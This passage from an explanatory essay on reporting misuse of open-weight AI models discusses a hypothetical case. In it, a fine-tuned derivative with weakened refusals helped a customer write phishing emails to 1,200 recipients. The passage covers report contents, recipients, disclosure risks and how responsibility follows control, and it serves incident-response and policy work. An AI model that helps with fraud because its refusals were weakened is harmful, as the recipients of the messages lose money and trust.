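| Access | The inference provider's API, and the country where the customer used the tool | The provider can find the right service, and the authorities can see which laws apply |
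| Safeguards | The filter on answers was running but looked only for threats; the provider's filter was off | Others can see what failed and what nobody had tried |
| Evidence | One message, the false link, the account's age and the results of the 20 tests | Recipients can judge the claim and repeat the tests |
| Harm | 1,200 recipients and two complaints; losses unknown | Recipients can decide how urgent it is |
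| Action | Account suspended, remaining messages stopped, bank informed | Nobody repeats work or assumes that someone else has done it |
| Withheld | The customer's identity, the recipients' addresses and the exact wording of the request | Recipients know that more exists and how to ask for it |
| Unknown | Whether someone had stolen the customer's account; whether the user has a copy of the model | Recipients don't mistake a gap for a negative finding |

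The company may struggle most with the second row. It knows the derivative by the name in the inference provider's catalogue, but the provider may have compressed the file or replaced it with a newer version. The company should therefore ask the provider for the hash and record it while it is still available. The company may have to rely on what the adapter declared on the hub for the model's ancestry.

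The last two rows help prevent misunderstandings. The EU code similarly asks signatories to record what they don't yet know. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that this information is often scattered, and that systems may overwrite it before a provider hears about the incident. The deployer's logs could also be overwritten, so the deployer should save the relevant part as soon as it discovers the misuse.

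### What each recipient can do

The inference provider can act fastest. It can switch on a filter for the derivative, look for the false link in new requests and warn other customers who use the model. If it keeps prompts, it can also search earlier requests. It could replace the derivative with the original model, although some customers' products might then work less well.

Hugging Face can look for other copies of the derivative and models built from it, and decide whether to restrict them. In this case, whoever adapted the model probably weakened its refusals by accident, so the most helpful first step may be to ask them to test it again and upload a corrected version.

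The original developer can repeat the 20 tests, find out what kind of fine-tuning weakened the refusals and try to make its next model more resistant. It can also publish advice for adapters and release a filter that catches similar requests. If the model has systemic risk and the developer has signed the EU code, a small company's voluntary report of more serious harm could start one of the deadlines by which the developer is legally required to tell the AI Office.

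Other deployers can check whether they use the same derivative, run the tests on their own systems and block the link. They don't need the customer's name for this, and sharing it would be unfair if someone had stolen the account. The company's admission that its filter looked only for threats may be useful to them for longer, because they might have made the same mistake.

The police can use legal powers to obtain the customer's identity and payment records, which the other recipients shouldn't normally have. The bank can warn its customers and ask the company that hosts the false website to take it down. Taking the site down stops people from entering their details there, whichever model wrote the message. A regulator can do little about a single case, but it might notice if 20 deployers reported the same derivative in a month.

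If the user has downloaded the derivative, they can still write as many notices as they like, but they lose the email tool, the website and perhaps their anonymity.

Reports about closed models can also help open-weight developers. Tse and colleagues suggest that these developers study abuse of comparable closed services to infer how people may be misusing downloaded models. For example, if Anthropic reports a new kind of fraud that it found among Claude users, Z.ai can test whether GLM-5.3 would help with it, but won't learn how many people have tried to use GLM-5.3 that way.

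### Why a deployer might not report

A company can protect a customer's privacy by sending different versions of a report to different recipients. Hugging Face needs the hash and the test results, and the police need the customer's records. A report to a public database can leave out the messages. This takes more work than sending everyone the same file, and a small company may need legal advice before it shares anything about a customer.

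The company may also worry about being sued. If it writes that its filter looked only for threats, it gives fraud victims evidence that it was careless. Signatories of the EU code agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm act legal compares this principle with the treatment of data breach reports under EU privacy law, which don't automatically lead to penalties, but doubts that the principle will hold in practice. It was also written for providers that report to the authorities, so it may not protect a deployer that voluntarily reports to a hub. NIST recommends a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action, for researchers who test models in good faith. Deployers would probably report more if lawmakers gave them similar protection for prompt and honest reports.

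A report can be wrong or malicious. A competitor might claim that a popular derivative helps criminals, hoping that Hugging Face will remove it. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can repeat the reporter's tests of the model, but claims about a user are much harder for outsiders to verify. Hugging Face should therefore base any action against the model on the tests, and leave accusations against the user to the deployer and the police.

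A report with too much detail can help the next criminal. Software developers usually keep a security flaw secret until they have prepared a fix, and then publish both. This works less well for open weights because a fix may never reach every copy, so the exact wording that defeated the refusals could remain useful for years. The company could give that wording only to the developer and to inference providers, who can test it and build filters, and publish a general warning that the derivative refuses less than its parent. NIST advises organisations to weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure before publishing an incident.

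Some evidence is illegal to share. Someone who attaches a child sexual abuse image to a report may be committing a crime, even if they want to help. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on this.

There may also be nobody to receive the report. Whoever adapted the model may be anonymous or may have abandoned the account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have reporting forms for their own systems, but it isn't obvious that a stranger's derivative of gpt-oss counts as an OpenAI system. Cybersecurity coordinators such as CERT accept reports about any company's products, but they focus on security flaws. The AI Incident Database accepts a wider range of reports, but a public record won't by itself make anyone change a filter.

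For this reason, a deployer shouldn't wait for one recipient to reply before it contacts the next. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a similar change to EU law, under which deployers of high-risk systems would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. The case is even stronger for open-weight models, because the developer may be slow to respond and can't switch the model off.

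### Whether responsibility should follow control

Even a complete report of misuse doesn't establish who is responsible for the harm. Tse and colleagues consider this unsettled when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Licences don't settle the question in practice. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly used even though the licence forbade it.

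Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* that each actor answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol have separate duties, and several of them may share responsibility for the same accident.

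In the email case, the fraudster would bear most of the blame. The company would have to explain why it let a customer email 40,000 people on their first day, and the adapter would have to explain why they hadn't tested the derivative before uploading it. The developer would answer for its tests and documentation, but not for the company's decision to let new customers send so many messages. This seems fairer than holding the developer responsible for everything or blaming only the user.

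Buytaert's list doesn't mention companies that only run other people's open-weight models. These companies control filters and customer accounts, so under his principle they would have duties too, but lawmakers would have to specify them.

His comparison with Drupal also has a limit. When Drupal's security team publishes a fix, most website owners want to install it because the flaw puts their own sites at risk, but someone who uses a model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

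Control should determine who must fix a problem, but the duty to report it should depend on what an actor has seen. Hugging Face controls whether it lists a derivative but can't see the fraud. An inference provider may see signs of fraud on many services but have no control over how those services treat their users. A fraudster who runs the model at home sees and controls everything but won't report the fraud.

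For these users, the developer's last effective decision is whether to publish the weights. Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He doesn't count ordinary fraud as catastrophic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has denied wanting to ban open-weight models, supports compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The two positions are compatible, since a government would need such tests to apply Buytaert's standard. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met his standard, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that.
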